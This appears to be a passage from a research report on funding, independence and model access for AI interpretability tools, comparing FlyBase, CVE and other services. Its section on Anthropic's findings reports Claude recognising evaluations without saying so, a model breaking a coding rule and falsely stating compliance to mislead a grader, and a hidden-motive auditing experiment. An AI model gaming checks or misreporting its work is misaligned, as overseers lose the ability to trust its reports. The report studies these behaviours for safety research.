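FlyBase does for fruit flies roughly what TAIR does for *Arabidopsis*. The National Human Genome Research Institute, part of NIH, had funded it since 1992 through grants to Harvard. Harvard passed some of the money to teams at Indiana University and the University of Cambridge. In April 2024 the institute renewed the grant until January 2029. The award record, as copied in AI Analytics' *FlyBase*, lists $2,127,948 for the first year.

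In May 2025 the US government cancelled more than $2 billion in funding to Harvard during a dispute with the university. FlyBase had no part in the dispute, but it lost its grant with more than three and a half years left to run. The Indiana and Cambridge teams also lost their funding, because it came through Harvard. Harvard paid the FlyBase staff at Harvard for about three months and then stopped. The Transmitter's *Harvard University lays off fly database team* reports that these staff learned in a video meeting on 11 August that their jobs would end in October.

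The emergency appeal raised about $150,000 for the American teams, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*. That is 7% of the old annual grant, or enough for 26 days at the previous rate of spending. Larger donors filled some of the gap. FlyBase (2025) thanked the Wellcome Trust, The Navigation Fund and several individuals, among others, and announced in October that the database would stay online for another year. But six long-standing members of the team had already left.

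Many laboratories wanted to help but could not easily pay because, as FlyBase explained to its users, some research grants allow fees for a service but not donations. FlyBase had collected user fees through Harvard, but the cancellation ended that arrangement too, so staff at Cambridge and Indiana had to set up new ways to send invoices during the crisis. A maintainer of an interpretability tool could avoid this at very little cost by setting up invoicing through a fiscal sponsor while the tool still has other funding.

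FlyBase (2026) reported in March that the American teams had their federal money back. The Cambridge team was still without its money, because the government had also ended payments that pass through American grants to foreign institutions. Cambridge now asks for $250 a year for each fly researcher in a laboratory. In its emergency appeal, the University of Cambridge said the lost grant had paid five curators. If each costs $80,000 a year, 1,600 researchers would have to contribute every year to keep all five. FlyBase had already asked for $150 per person on its home page in 2022, after an earlier federal cut, according to EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia.

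The Cambridge team expects that without contributions FlyBase will become "frozen", with the old entries still online but few new ones. This would also harm services that build on it. Virtual Fly Brain's *FlyBase Funding* (2026) explains that the site's searches for genes and fly stocks rely on FlyBase's records, so new findings would stop reaching its users too, even though Virtual Fly Brain has separate funding from Wellcome. Neuronpedia similarly relies on SAELens, and TransformerLens on Hugging Face's library, so funding only the most visible tool can leave it vulnerable if the software it depends on loses support.

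FlyBase was still publishing updates in June 2026. It plans to move into the Alliance of Genome Resources, a shared database for several laboratory organisms, by 2028. The Alliance should save money by maintaining one system instead of many. But the National Human Genome Research Institute also funds the Alliance, so the merger will not reduce FlyBase's dependence on that institute.

### The CVE catalogue

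The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, is CVE-2014-0160. The numbers let a software company, a security firm and a hospital's IT department know they are talking about the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A board drawn largely from the security community advises on how the programme works.

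CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* values the contract at $57.8 million, with options running to March 2026. If this covered two years, the cost was about $29 million a year, though part of it probably paid for related work such as MITRE's catalogue of common weakness types.

On Tuesday 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that funding for the CVE programme would lapse the next day. Late that night, CISA used an option to extend the contract, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports. The extension gave the programme another 11 months. The catalogue stayed online, but security teams around the world had spent a day planning for its loss.

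Supporters of the programme responded by announcing a non-profit CVE Foundation, which they hoped would give it a more secure and international home. Kent Landfield, one of the foundation's officers, said in a statement quoted by Security Boulevard that CVE was "too important to be vulnerable itself". The European Union's cybersecurity agency launched its own database, and private companies reserved blocks of CVE numbers so they could keep assigning them if MITRE had to stop.

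These were sensible precautions, but a rival catalogue is a poor substitute. Anyone can copy the list of flaws, but if two organisations then number new flaws differently, every security product has to match the two lists, and people will sometimes patch the wrong thing. A successor to MITRE would need existing users to accept its numbers. Neuronpedia's web addresses have a similar role on a much smaller scale, because researchers cite them to identify particular features.

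CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. Brumfield, in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, cites sources who believe the programme has moved from discretionary money to a protected line in CISA's budget. According to daily.dev's summary of the article, the board learned in January 2026 that funding would last well beyond March, but even its members can't see the contract. The programme is safer than it was in April 2025, but it still has only one government funder and one operator, and the foundation has not replaced either.

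### Funders, commitments, fees and successors

| Service | Main funders | Length of commitment | Charges to users | Who could take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Foundations, agencies and about 280 members | Three to five years for the newest gifts | Voluntary membership | Others could copy the papers, but would need new moderators |
| Protein Data Bank | Three US agencies, plus funders of the partner centres | Probably five years in the US | None | Partner centres that already distribute the data |
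| TAIR | Subscribers around the world | Up to three years in at least one contract | Required for full access | Others could use the older data, but would need curators |
| FlyBase | One US institute, with emergency donors | Nearly five years on paper, cancelled after one | Voluntary contributions | The Alliance of Genome Resources, planned for 2028 |
| CVE | One US agency | Undisclosed | None | Others could copy the list, but users would have to accept a new authority |

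If funders make their decisions independently, a service with several funders is more likely to lose some of its funding in a given year than a service with one, but much less likely to lose all of it. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. A service with one funder then has a 10% chance of losing everything. With three equal funders, the chance of losing at least one is 27%, but the chance of losing all three is only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

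Having several funders gives a resource less protection if they tend to leave together. Three agencies fund the American part of the Protein Data Bank, but they all answer to the same president and Congress, so the European and Japanese centres protect the database better than a fourth US agency would. FlyBase had teams at several institutions, but nearly all their core money came through one award to one university. NDIF has the same weakness. Its NSF award runs until April 2028, but a dispute between the government and Northeastern could end it sooner.

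Long commitments are useful mainly because they let an organisation keep its staff. They protect against a funder losing interest, but much less against a government willing to cancel them. FlyBase had a longer commitment than nearly any interpretability project has, and lost it within about a year. TAIR was promised less money but had several years' notice, which gave its staff time to found a non-profit, set prices and find buyers. For a small team, a firm promise of 12 months' notice before a grant ends could be worth more than a grant that is nominally a year longer.

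TAIR is also the only one of the five that makes its users pay for full access, and that income has funded it since 2014. A university that stops paying loses access. FlyBase asks for contributions and can't be sure of funding five salaries. Timing and the size of the two communities may partly explain the difference, but free-riding is an obvious explanation, because a laboratory that ignores FlyBase's appeal can still use the whole website.

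The Protein Data Bank has the best arrangement for succession because other centres already do the work every day. At the other services, people are the hardest to replace: arXiv's moderators, the curators who read papers for TAIR and FlyBase, and the staff whose numbering decisions CVE's users trust. Keeping a spare copy of an interpretability tool's files costs little and is worthwhile, but a second team that can run the tool gives much better protection. The university at Ansbach that installed NDIF's software has come closest to providing such a team, though with eight GPUs and no long-term funding.

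### Limits of the comparison

All five services survived, which biases the evidence. If 20 databases lost their grants and tried subscriptions, and 18 closed, someone who studied only the two survivors would conclude that subscriptions always work, when they worked 10% of the time. TAIR is good evidence that a scientific database can support itself through subscriptions, but not of how likely this is. Briefly's *Model organism databases face budget cuts and closures* shows that FlyBase's troubles are part of a wider problem.

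The survivors also had unusually large and loyal communities. More than 30,000 researchers use *Arabidopsis* or data about it, and fly researchers have worked with shared catalogues of mutations since 1934. Donors rescued FlyBase partly because so many of them had used it throughout their careers. A three-year-old tool has had less time to build such loyalty.

Biological data keep their value much longer than most interpretability tools. If a protein structure loses 2% of its usefulness each year, its total future value is 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 times its value in the first year. If a set of SAEs loses half its usefulness each year as researchers move to newer models and methods, the total is 1 ÷ 0.5, or twice the first year's value. The case for storing protein structures indefinitely is very strong, but a funder of SAEs should decide in advance when to stop hosting them. Libraries and inference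 services fall in between.

Inference services also differ from these databases in their computing costs. The databases spend most of their money on people who check, organise and present information, and an extra visitor costs very little. An inference service has to buy or borrow expensive GPUs before its first user arrives, so subscriptions would have to cover computing as well as salaries.

Finally, none of these services needs a company's permission to study its subject. Fly researchers, for example, breed their own flies. CVE is the closest to an interpretability group, since it publishes flaws in companies' products, and some of those companies assign the CVE numbers for flaws in their own products. But an outside researcher can usually buy the program, test it and report a flaw even if its maker would rather they didn't. An interpretability researcher can examine the activations of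 Claude or ChatGPT only if Anthropic or OpenAI agrees.

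## Access to the internals of the most capable models

Anyone can pay to use Claude or ChatGPT, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the models' weights or activations. Outside researchers can tell from text output that a model is able to write a working program, but not which internal computations produced it.

### What each level of access allows

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, compare closed and open-weight models by the conclusions each can support. Their discussion implies four levels of access:

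| Access | What it adds | What researchers can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text output | Replies only | Show that a system can do something at least once | ChatGPT in a browser |
| Output probabilities | The model's probability for each possible next token | Measure confidence and compare answers the model rarely gives | The original GPT-3 |
| Open weights | A fixed copy, with all its activations | Test which internal computations affect an answer | Llama 3.1 |
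| Open weights, training data and checkpoints | A record of how the model learned | Trace a behaviour back to its origin in training | OLMo, Pythia |

Closed models can change without notice, which makes even simple tests of behaviour unreliable. For example, researchers tested the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers and found that performance differed by as much as 60%. Neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available, so nobody can repeat the tests on them.

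Researchers also can't tell how much of a reply comes from the language model itself. A commercial product may add hidden instructions, search the web, use a calculator or filter the answer. If one product is better at arithmetic than another, that could be entirely because it uses a calculator.

Text output also hides most of what the model computed. One test of physical common sense describes a camper who forgot a pillow and filled an old sweater to use instead. The researcher checks whether the model gives "leaves", an odd but possible filling, a higher probability than "water", an impossible one. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5% for "leaves" and 0.001% for "water". A researcher who sees only text would get "leaves" about once in 200 replies and "water" once in 100,000, but one who sees the probabilities needs only one run. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no current closed model that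 provides the full probabilities, and none at all that provides internal states.

Open weights solve most of these problems, but not all. A high test score, for example, may only mean that the model saw the questions during training, and checking this requires the training data. Of the 40 models on Neuronpedia's front page, only three (two OLMo models and one Pythia) belong to families that publish their data and checkpoints.

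Michaelov and colleagues conclude that researchers should use an open-weight model whenever they can, and that reviewers may reject a paper that fails to justify a closed one. This is good advice for anyone making general claims about language models, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to understand the most capable ones. Michaelov and colleagues reply that companies' claims of better performance need evidence of a fair comparison, but they accept closed models for results that anyone can verify, such as a mathematical proof. If a closed model proves a theorem that no open model can, researchers won't learn how it did so by studying an open model.

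### How far open models trail

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek said its V4 model, released in April 2026, was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. This is DeepSeek's estimate of its own model, and both sides have released newer models since. Outsiders also can't compare open models with the unreleased ones that labs use internally.

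Open-weight models can fall further behind the leading models in ability even if the lag in months stays constant. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If open-weight developers stayed six months behind a lab whose models were improving twice as fast as before, they would be missing twice as much progress.

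In practice, many outside researchers study models that are much further behind. For example, the two largest models NDIF lists are about two years old. Better hosting could remove most of this delay without help from Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Reading a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire has shown that an outside company can study a very large model. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and training an SAE on them.

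Goodfire started with SGLang, an open-source program that runs large models quickly. SGLang gets its speed partly by mixing many texts together and cutting long ones into pieces, so it isn't obvious which activations belong to which word. Goodfire's version copies the activations to a spare area of GPU memory while the model keeps running. A second process moves them to ordinary memory, and a third sorts them by text and writes them to disk.

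The engineers also gave the model text prepared in advance instead of having it write during the collection, because a model can read thousands of words at once but has to write them one at a time.

At 100 tokens a second, collecting activations for 3 billion tokens would have taken 347 days. Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens a second on each machine of eight GPUs. With ten machines, the job takes

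3 billion tokens ÷ (10 × 14,000 tokens per second) ≈ 6 hours

That is 480 GPU-hours, or $960 at $2 an hour. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes, which would cost $660 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. These figures cover one layer. Tracing a computation through the whole model would cost much more, because saving 60 layers would take about 2 petabytes, at nearly $40,000 a month.

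Engineers are probably the main expense in a run like this. If two of them spent three months on the software at $150,000 a year each, their pay would come to $75,000, or 78 times the GPU bill. A shared service could pay for that work once for everybody. At Goodfire's speed, one machine with eight GPUs would finish the job in two and a half days, and NDIF already has one with eight large GPUs.

Goodfire used the SAE to change the model's reasoning while the model was working on code. The company published examples but no score for how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations. The run is therefore better evidence that outsiders can collect the data than that they can understand the model.

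### What Anthropic found inside Claude

Anthropic's work with natural language autoencoders, paired models that put activations into words, shows what a lab can learn from its own closed models. The descriptions suggest that Claude recognises tests more often than it says. On a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised the test in 16% of transcripts, although it never mentioned this in writing. According to Anthropic's summary, the figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

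To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted it if the description of even one token referred to a test. Small errors add up under this rule. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, the share of transcripts counted by mistake would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

The team used a similar figure, 4%, as its noise floor, because the method flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work. The 16% and 26% are well above that. The team also rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests, and the signs of recognition fell or stayed the same in all of them. The percentages are still useful only for comparing tests, since they don't measure how strongly Claude suspects it is being tested.

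The descriptions also helped to explain odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The team suspected that someone had translated training questions into English but left the answers in the original language. They then found such data. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule against using macros (small reusable pieces of code) and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

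In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive and asked an AI auditor to find it. With natural language autoencoders, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

Outsiders can repeat much of this on open-weight models, but they can't check the claims about Claude:

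| Anthropic's finding | What outsiders can do | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude often recognises tests without saying so | Compare public tests with public chat records on Gemma or Llama | Claude's activations and Anthropic's user data |
| Faulty training data made Claude switch languages | Train an open model on similar faulty data and see whether the descriptions reveal it | Anthropic's training data and the early version of Opus 4.6 |
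| The descriptions help an auditor find a hidden motive | Give an open model a hidden motive and repeat the contest | The version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic used |

Cost is not a serious obstacle to the first two columns. The main stage of training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost $1,152 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Even Claude's visible behaviour can be hard to reproduce. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a user asked for an odd number after instructions saying that even numbers earn a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number in the original setup, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce this result through the service Anthropic sells to the public.

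### Whether findings carry over to closed models

Methods seem to carry over from one model to another better than particular findings do. Natural language autoencoders have worked on three Claude models and on Gemma and Llama. Outsiders can also invent such methods without access to a closed model. A researcher named Chalnev, probably the Sviatoslav Chalnev whom the Long-Term Future Fund supported, developed a closely related technique at about the same time as Anthropic.

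Findings about how a particular model works transfer less dependably to other models, even within one company. When asked for a rhyming couplet, both Claude Haiku 3.5 and Opus 4.6 appear to choose the rhyme "rabbit" before starting the second line. Anthropic's team edited the text description of the model's activations to say "mouse", converted it back into activations and replaced the originals with these. Haiku consistently changed its rhyme, but Opus did not. A less direct method then worked on Opus about half the time. The team had read the two models at different layers, which may explain the difference, but an outsider with only the Haiku result would have wrongly expected the first method to work consistently on Opus.

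A result that holds for Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo is more likely to hold for Claude than one tested only on Gemma. But these models are all less capable than Claude, so they can't show whether something new appears in more capable models. Outsiders can use open models to make specific predictions, and Anthropic or a trusted assessor could then test a few of those predictions on Claude.

### Dependence on Chinese models

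Much of this work relies on models that Chinese companies have chosen to release. Of the 40 models on Neuronpedia's front page, 13 are Chinese, 12 from Alibaba and one from DeepSeek. OpenAI and Meta supply three each.

The 33% share understates how much research on large models depends on Chinese ones. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both large models, are Chinese, while the newest Google model on the page has 31 billion parameters. There are alternatives, such as France's trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4, but without the Chinese models, researchers would have very few families to compare at that size.

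In a report published on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. The Record described the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

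Any effect on publicly funded interpretability services has to be inferred. The recommendation is not law, and NDIF's award is a cooperative agreement, which US law treats differently from a contract to supply the government. But NSF could adopt a similar rule for its awards, either because Congress required it or to avoid a dispute. NDIF would then have to remove DeepSeek-R1, and the largest well-known model left on its list would be Llama 3.1 405B. Neuronpedia could probably keep its Qwen models, since most of its known supporters are private, but a university team with federal money might have to stop using them.

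A ban that covered research would also make it harder to investigate the risk that worries the chairs. If a Chinese model had been trained to insert weaknesses into code for certain customers, researchers would want to run it on an isolated machine and read its activations. An exemption for such work would have few drawbacks. The chairs' other proposal could help interpretability a great deal, especially if the new American models were released with their training data.

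### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

One way to study a closed model is to work inside the company that owns it. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | Subject | Scope | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests and records | A public report that covers released models only |
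| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints and training data | Two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent publication |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Goodfire's researchers use its own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some public findings |

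Only Goodfire's assignment clearly centres on interpretability. OpenAI describes the assignment's aims as monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire could still make OpenAI's models safer, but outside researchers will learn only what the two companies decide to publish.

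Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees the text before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report.

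Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

OpenAI can also request delays. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable when a finding would help an attacker, but even a modest delay matters in this field. Transluce's six weeks should end in mid-January 2027. If OpenAI asked for 90 days, the report would become public in mid-April, when people might already be using a newer model.

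Redactions could be especially damaging to interpretability research, because its evidence often consists of activations, details of a model's design and examples from its training data, all of which a company can reasonably call confidential. If this evidence were redacted, a report could still state that a model contains a representation of being tested, but readers would have no way to check the claim.

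The new terms improve on some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That may happen, since Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details are not final.

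### A remote interface to closed models

David Bau's 2024 memo on NDIF proposes another route, in which a company would keep its weights and let researchers send experiments through NNsight, as they already do to NDIF's open-weight models. Any approved researcher could then repeat a published result, which isn't possible when access is limited to four teams under confidentiality agreements. An interface would also be easier to withdraw than open weights. Bau points out that Stability AI had no practical way to recall its image generator after people used it to make sexual images of children.

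Companies' most obvious worry is theft of the weights. Bau's answer is to limit downloads, because researchers can do most of their calculations on the host's machines and take away only small results. The time needed to steal a model is at least

model size ÷ (number of users × daily limit per user)

If 100 users were each limited to 10 megabytes a day, copying a trillion-parameter model of 2,000 gigabytes would take 2,000 days, even if every user took part. A rougher copy, at half a byte per parameter, would still take 500 days, which would give the operator plenty of time to notice.

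The same limit would prevent some legitimate work. Goodfire's 33 terabytes of activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking would take 33,000 days to download, so researchers would have to train their SAEs on the company's machines. An SAE with a billion parameters is only about 2 gigabytes, and the company could review it and make an exception to release it.

Download limits do much less to protect trade secrets, because a description of a model's design fits in a few kilobytes and a competitor could learn more from a small set of activations than from the text the model produces. Bau suggests that neutral hosts, which have no competing product, could also protect the developer's secrets. But a neutral host would need its own copy of the weights, giving thieves a second target. A lab would probably rather run the interface itself, allow only certain operations and hide the parts of the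 design it considers most sensitive.

Outsiders would then have to trust that the interface ran the same model as the commercial product. They could ask both the same questions, but hidden instructions and filters might make the answers differ even if the weights were identical. An assessor embedded in the company could help by checking that the two sets of weights match.

Another objection is that access to activations could help someone find ways around a model's refusals. This is a real risk, but it is smaller than with open weights because the company can record every experiment and close an account. The company could also start by giving access to a model it no longer sells, from which competitors would learn less of value. If Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 after retiring it, researchers could check some of what the company has reported about that model.

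## How funders affect independence and what happens when one leaves

A company that opens a model to outside researchers can close it again, and a donor can let a grant lapse. The harm depends on how much that funder controlled. For an interpretability project, independence has four parts, and a user or donor can test each of them separately:

| Part of independence | How to test it | Example |
|---|---|---|
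| Choosing the work | Compare what users asked for with what the team built, and check who paid | Decode Research spends staff time preparing the labs' releases |
| Publishing | Read the contract to see who may delay, edit or stop a release | OpenAI can ask its embedded assessors for delays and redactions |
| Controlling code and data | Check the licence, the domain and the administrator accounts | Anyone can copy Neuronpedia's files, but not its web address |
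| Surviving a funder's exit | Work out how long the reserve would last without the largest funder | FlyBase's emergency appeal covered 26 days of its old grant |

A project can diversify its funding and still depend on AI companies for access to their models. According to the newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the evaluator METR deliberately found donors outside the usual AI safety network. But METR can't test an unreleased model unless the company that made it agrees, and no law requires the company to agree.

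### Sponsors and medical research

The best evidence on how sponsors affect research comes from medicine. Most reports of clinical trials name their funders, and trials in one area often have similar designs, so researchers can sort them by sponsor and compare the results, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. The main review of such comparisons, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, was last updated in 2017 and combines 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials.

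Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, gives its results as risk ratios:

risk ratio = share of company-sponsored studies that favour the product ÷ share of other studies that favour it

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to have favourable results on whether a drug or device worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, the shares for sponsored studies would be about 64% and 67%. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did.

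The usual quality checks did not explain the gap. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or chose which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A company can run a technically sound trial that still favors its product, for example by comparing it with a weak alternative. Some of the gap may not be bias, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

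Mixed funding may help independence a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). But the two groups of trials may have tested different kinds of treatment, so the extra funders may not explain the difference.

Industry-sponsored studies don't always show larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, showed larger effects when they had no industry money. But 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of 28 others. Chance could explain a difference that size in so few studies.

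### Technology companies and academics

Technology companies also pay for much of the research about their products. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics or fairness, 19 (58%) had. These shares rose to 84% and 97% when past jobs and support during their studies were included.

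These figures show how many academics have had contact with the companies, but not whether that contact changed their work. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the papers of funded and unfunded professors, and they say they can't prove that companies intended to influence anyone. They had no funding information for 118 of the 267 professors, and if none of those 118 had received company money, the 52% would fall to 29%. The difference between 52% and 58% is only two people.

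A newer study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring influence. It examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% of the articles revealed a tie. The definition of a tie is broad and includes writing a paper with a company employee.

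The study also found that company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and sparse in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. A reader could therefore find many sound studies of users' mistakes and far fewer of the platform's design. Bak-Coleman and West's team could not show that company money caused this pattern. Researchers who study platforms from the outside may need less help from a company.

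Funding can shift a field like interpretability even if no one changes a result. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose honest views already suit it. Suppose five researchers study users and five study design. A company funds four of the first group and one of the second, and a funded researcher writes three papers a year while an unfunded one writes one. The field then produces 13 papers a year on users and seven on design, even though all ten researchers did the work they wanted to do.

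Citations may strengthen the effect. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 and found that about 10% of papers acknowledged industry funding. Of these, 12% became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. The gap may exist because companies are good at picking strong researchers, but the work they choose gets more attention either way.

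The form of support may matter as much as who gives it. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 scientific papers that cite AI models. Papers whose authors had cloud credits from a company were 3.8 percentage points less likely to rely on an open-weight model, after allowing for field, year and type of funder. Papers with donated hardware or an allocation on a research computer were 1.1 points more likely to rely on one. Researchers can use a donated GPU to run any model whose weights are available, but can spend credits only with the company that issued them.

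This would be a problem for interpretability, which needs a model's activations. But only 940 papers acknowledged such credits, and half of the difference disappeared after Trišović and Sivaloganathan controlled for model size. The difference also became statistically insignificant when they included only papers with complete information about the authors' countries. Some researchers surely asked for credits because they had already decided to use a closed model.

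### What inspecting the code misses

Developers of open tools can reasonably reply to the medical evidence that anyone can read the code of TransformerLens, rerun an experiment or compare one engine with another, which is how Lin's team found errors in other people's engines. A sponsor who added a flaw that served its interests to a popular library would run a serious risk of being caught.

But people can inspect only what someone has built. Suppose a lab pays half of a team's salaries and wants its newest method on the website, while users want a tool for checking the lab's published claims on open-weight models. The team builds what the lab asked for, and the code is correct, but reading it wouldn't reveal that the team never started the other tool. The tobacco industry's research council worked similarly. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that it funded plenty of good science, but most of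 its money went to subjects other than the effects of smoking on health.

Safety research at AI companies may have a similar gap. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies concentrate on work before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and pay less attention to problems that appear once the model is in use, such as bias.

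It is hard to prove that a funder is responsible for a missing tool, because the team may have been too small to build it or nobody may have proposed it. Coefficient Giving's staff write in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that large gaps in AI safety persist mainly because funders receive no promising applications to fill them. A tool project could provide better evidence by publishing the requests it turned down, with reasons, and naming who paid for each major feature. That might take a maintainer an hour or two a month.

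### Relying on one large donor

Philanthropists have preferences too. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for detecting dangerous AI systems from public information, recommends philanthropic money because it avoids dependence on the companies under scrutiny. It also warns that AI safety donors have assumptions about the nature and timing of the risk, and that most of these donors are in the United States.

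A donor's preferences matter more when it provides most of the money. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Benjamin Todd estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's grants. Individual organisations often got 80% of their money from it. When Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, groups in those areas could apply for only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, by Todd's estimate. In one round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which Todd has helped recommend grants, they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as before.

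A dominant donor can influence plans without asking for anything. Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, recalls in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that people in strategy meetings have asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. Lewars suggests testing whether a field is too concentrated by asking if another funder could become a group's main supporter should the present one leave. Lewars thinks that for many of Coefficient's grantees, no other funder could. Lewars discloses running an advisory business and a small fund that would benefit from more donors spreading their money.

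Coefficient Giving agrees with part of this criticism. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it admits that it was slow to expand its support for technical safety research and is glad that the pooled fund AISTOF was already making independent grants there. But Coefficient is also taking a larger part in choosing the work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient closed an open call for proposals so that staff could spend more time on strategy and recruiting people to start projects. A maintainer with a useful library but no contacts at Coefficient could lose out as a result.

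### Concentration and runway

Funding concentration is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the budget:

*C* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *sₙ*²

*C* is 1 with a single funder and 1/*n* with *n* equal funders. Squaring gives the largest shares the most weight, so adding several tiny donors to one huge donor hardly lowers *C*.

To see how long a project could operate after its largest funder left, assume that it keeps spending at the same rate and finds no replacement. Its runway in months is then

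12 × reserve ÷ (largest share × annual budget)

Take a project with an annual budget of $600,000 and a reserve of $300,000:

| Funders' shares | Concentration | Yearly income lost | Monthly shortfall | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
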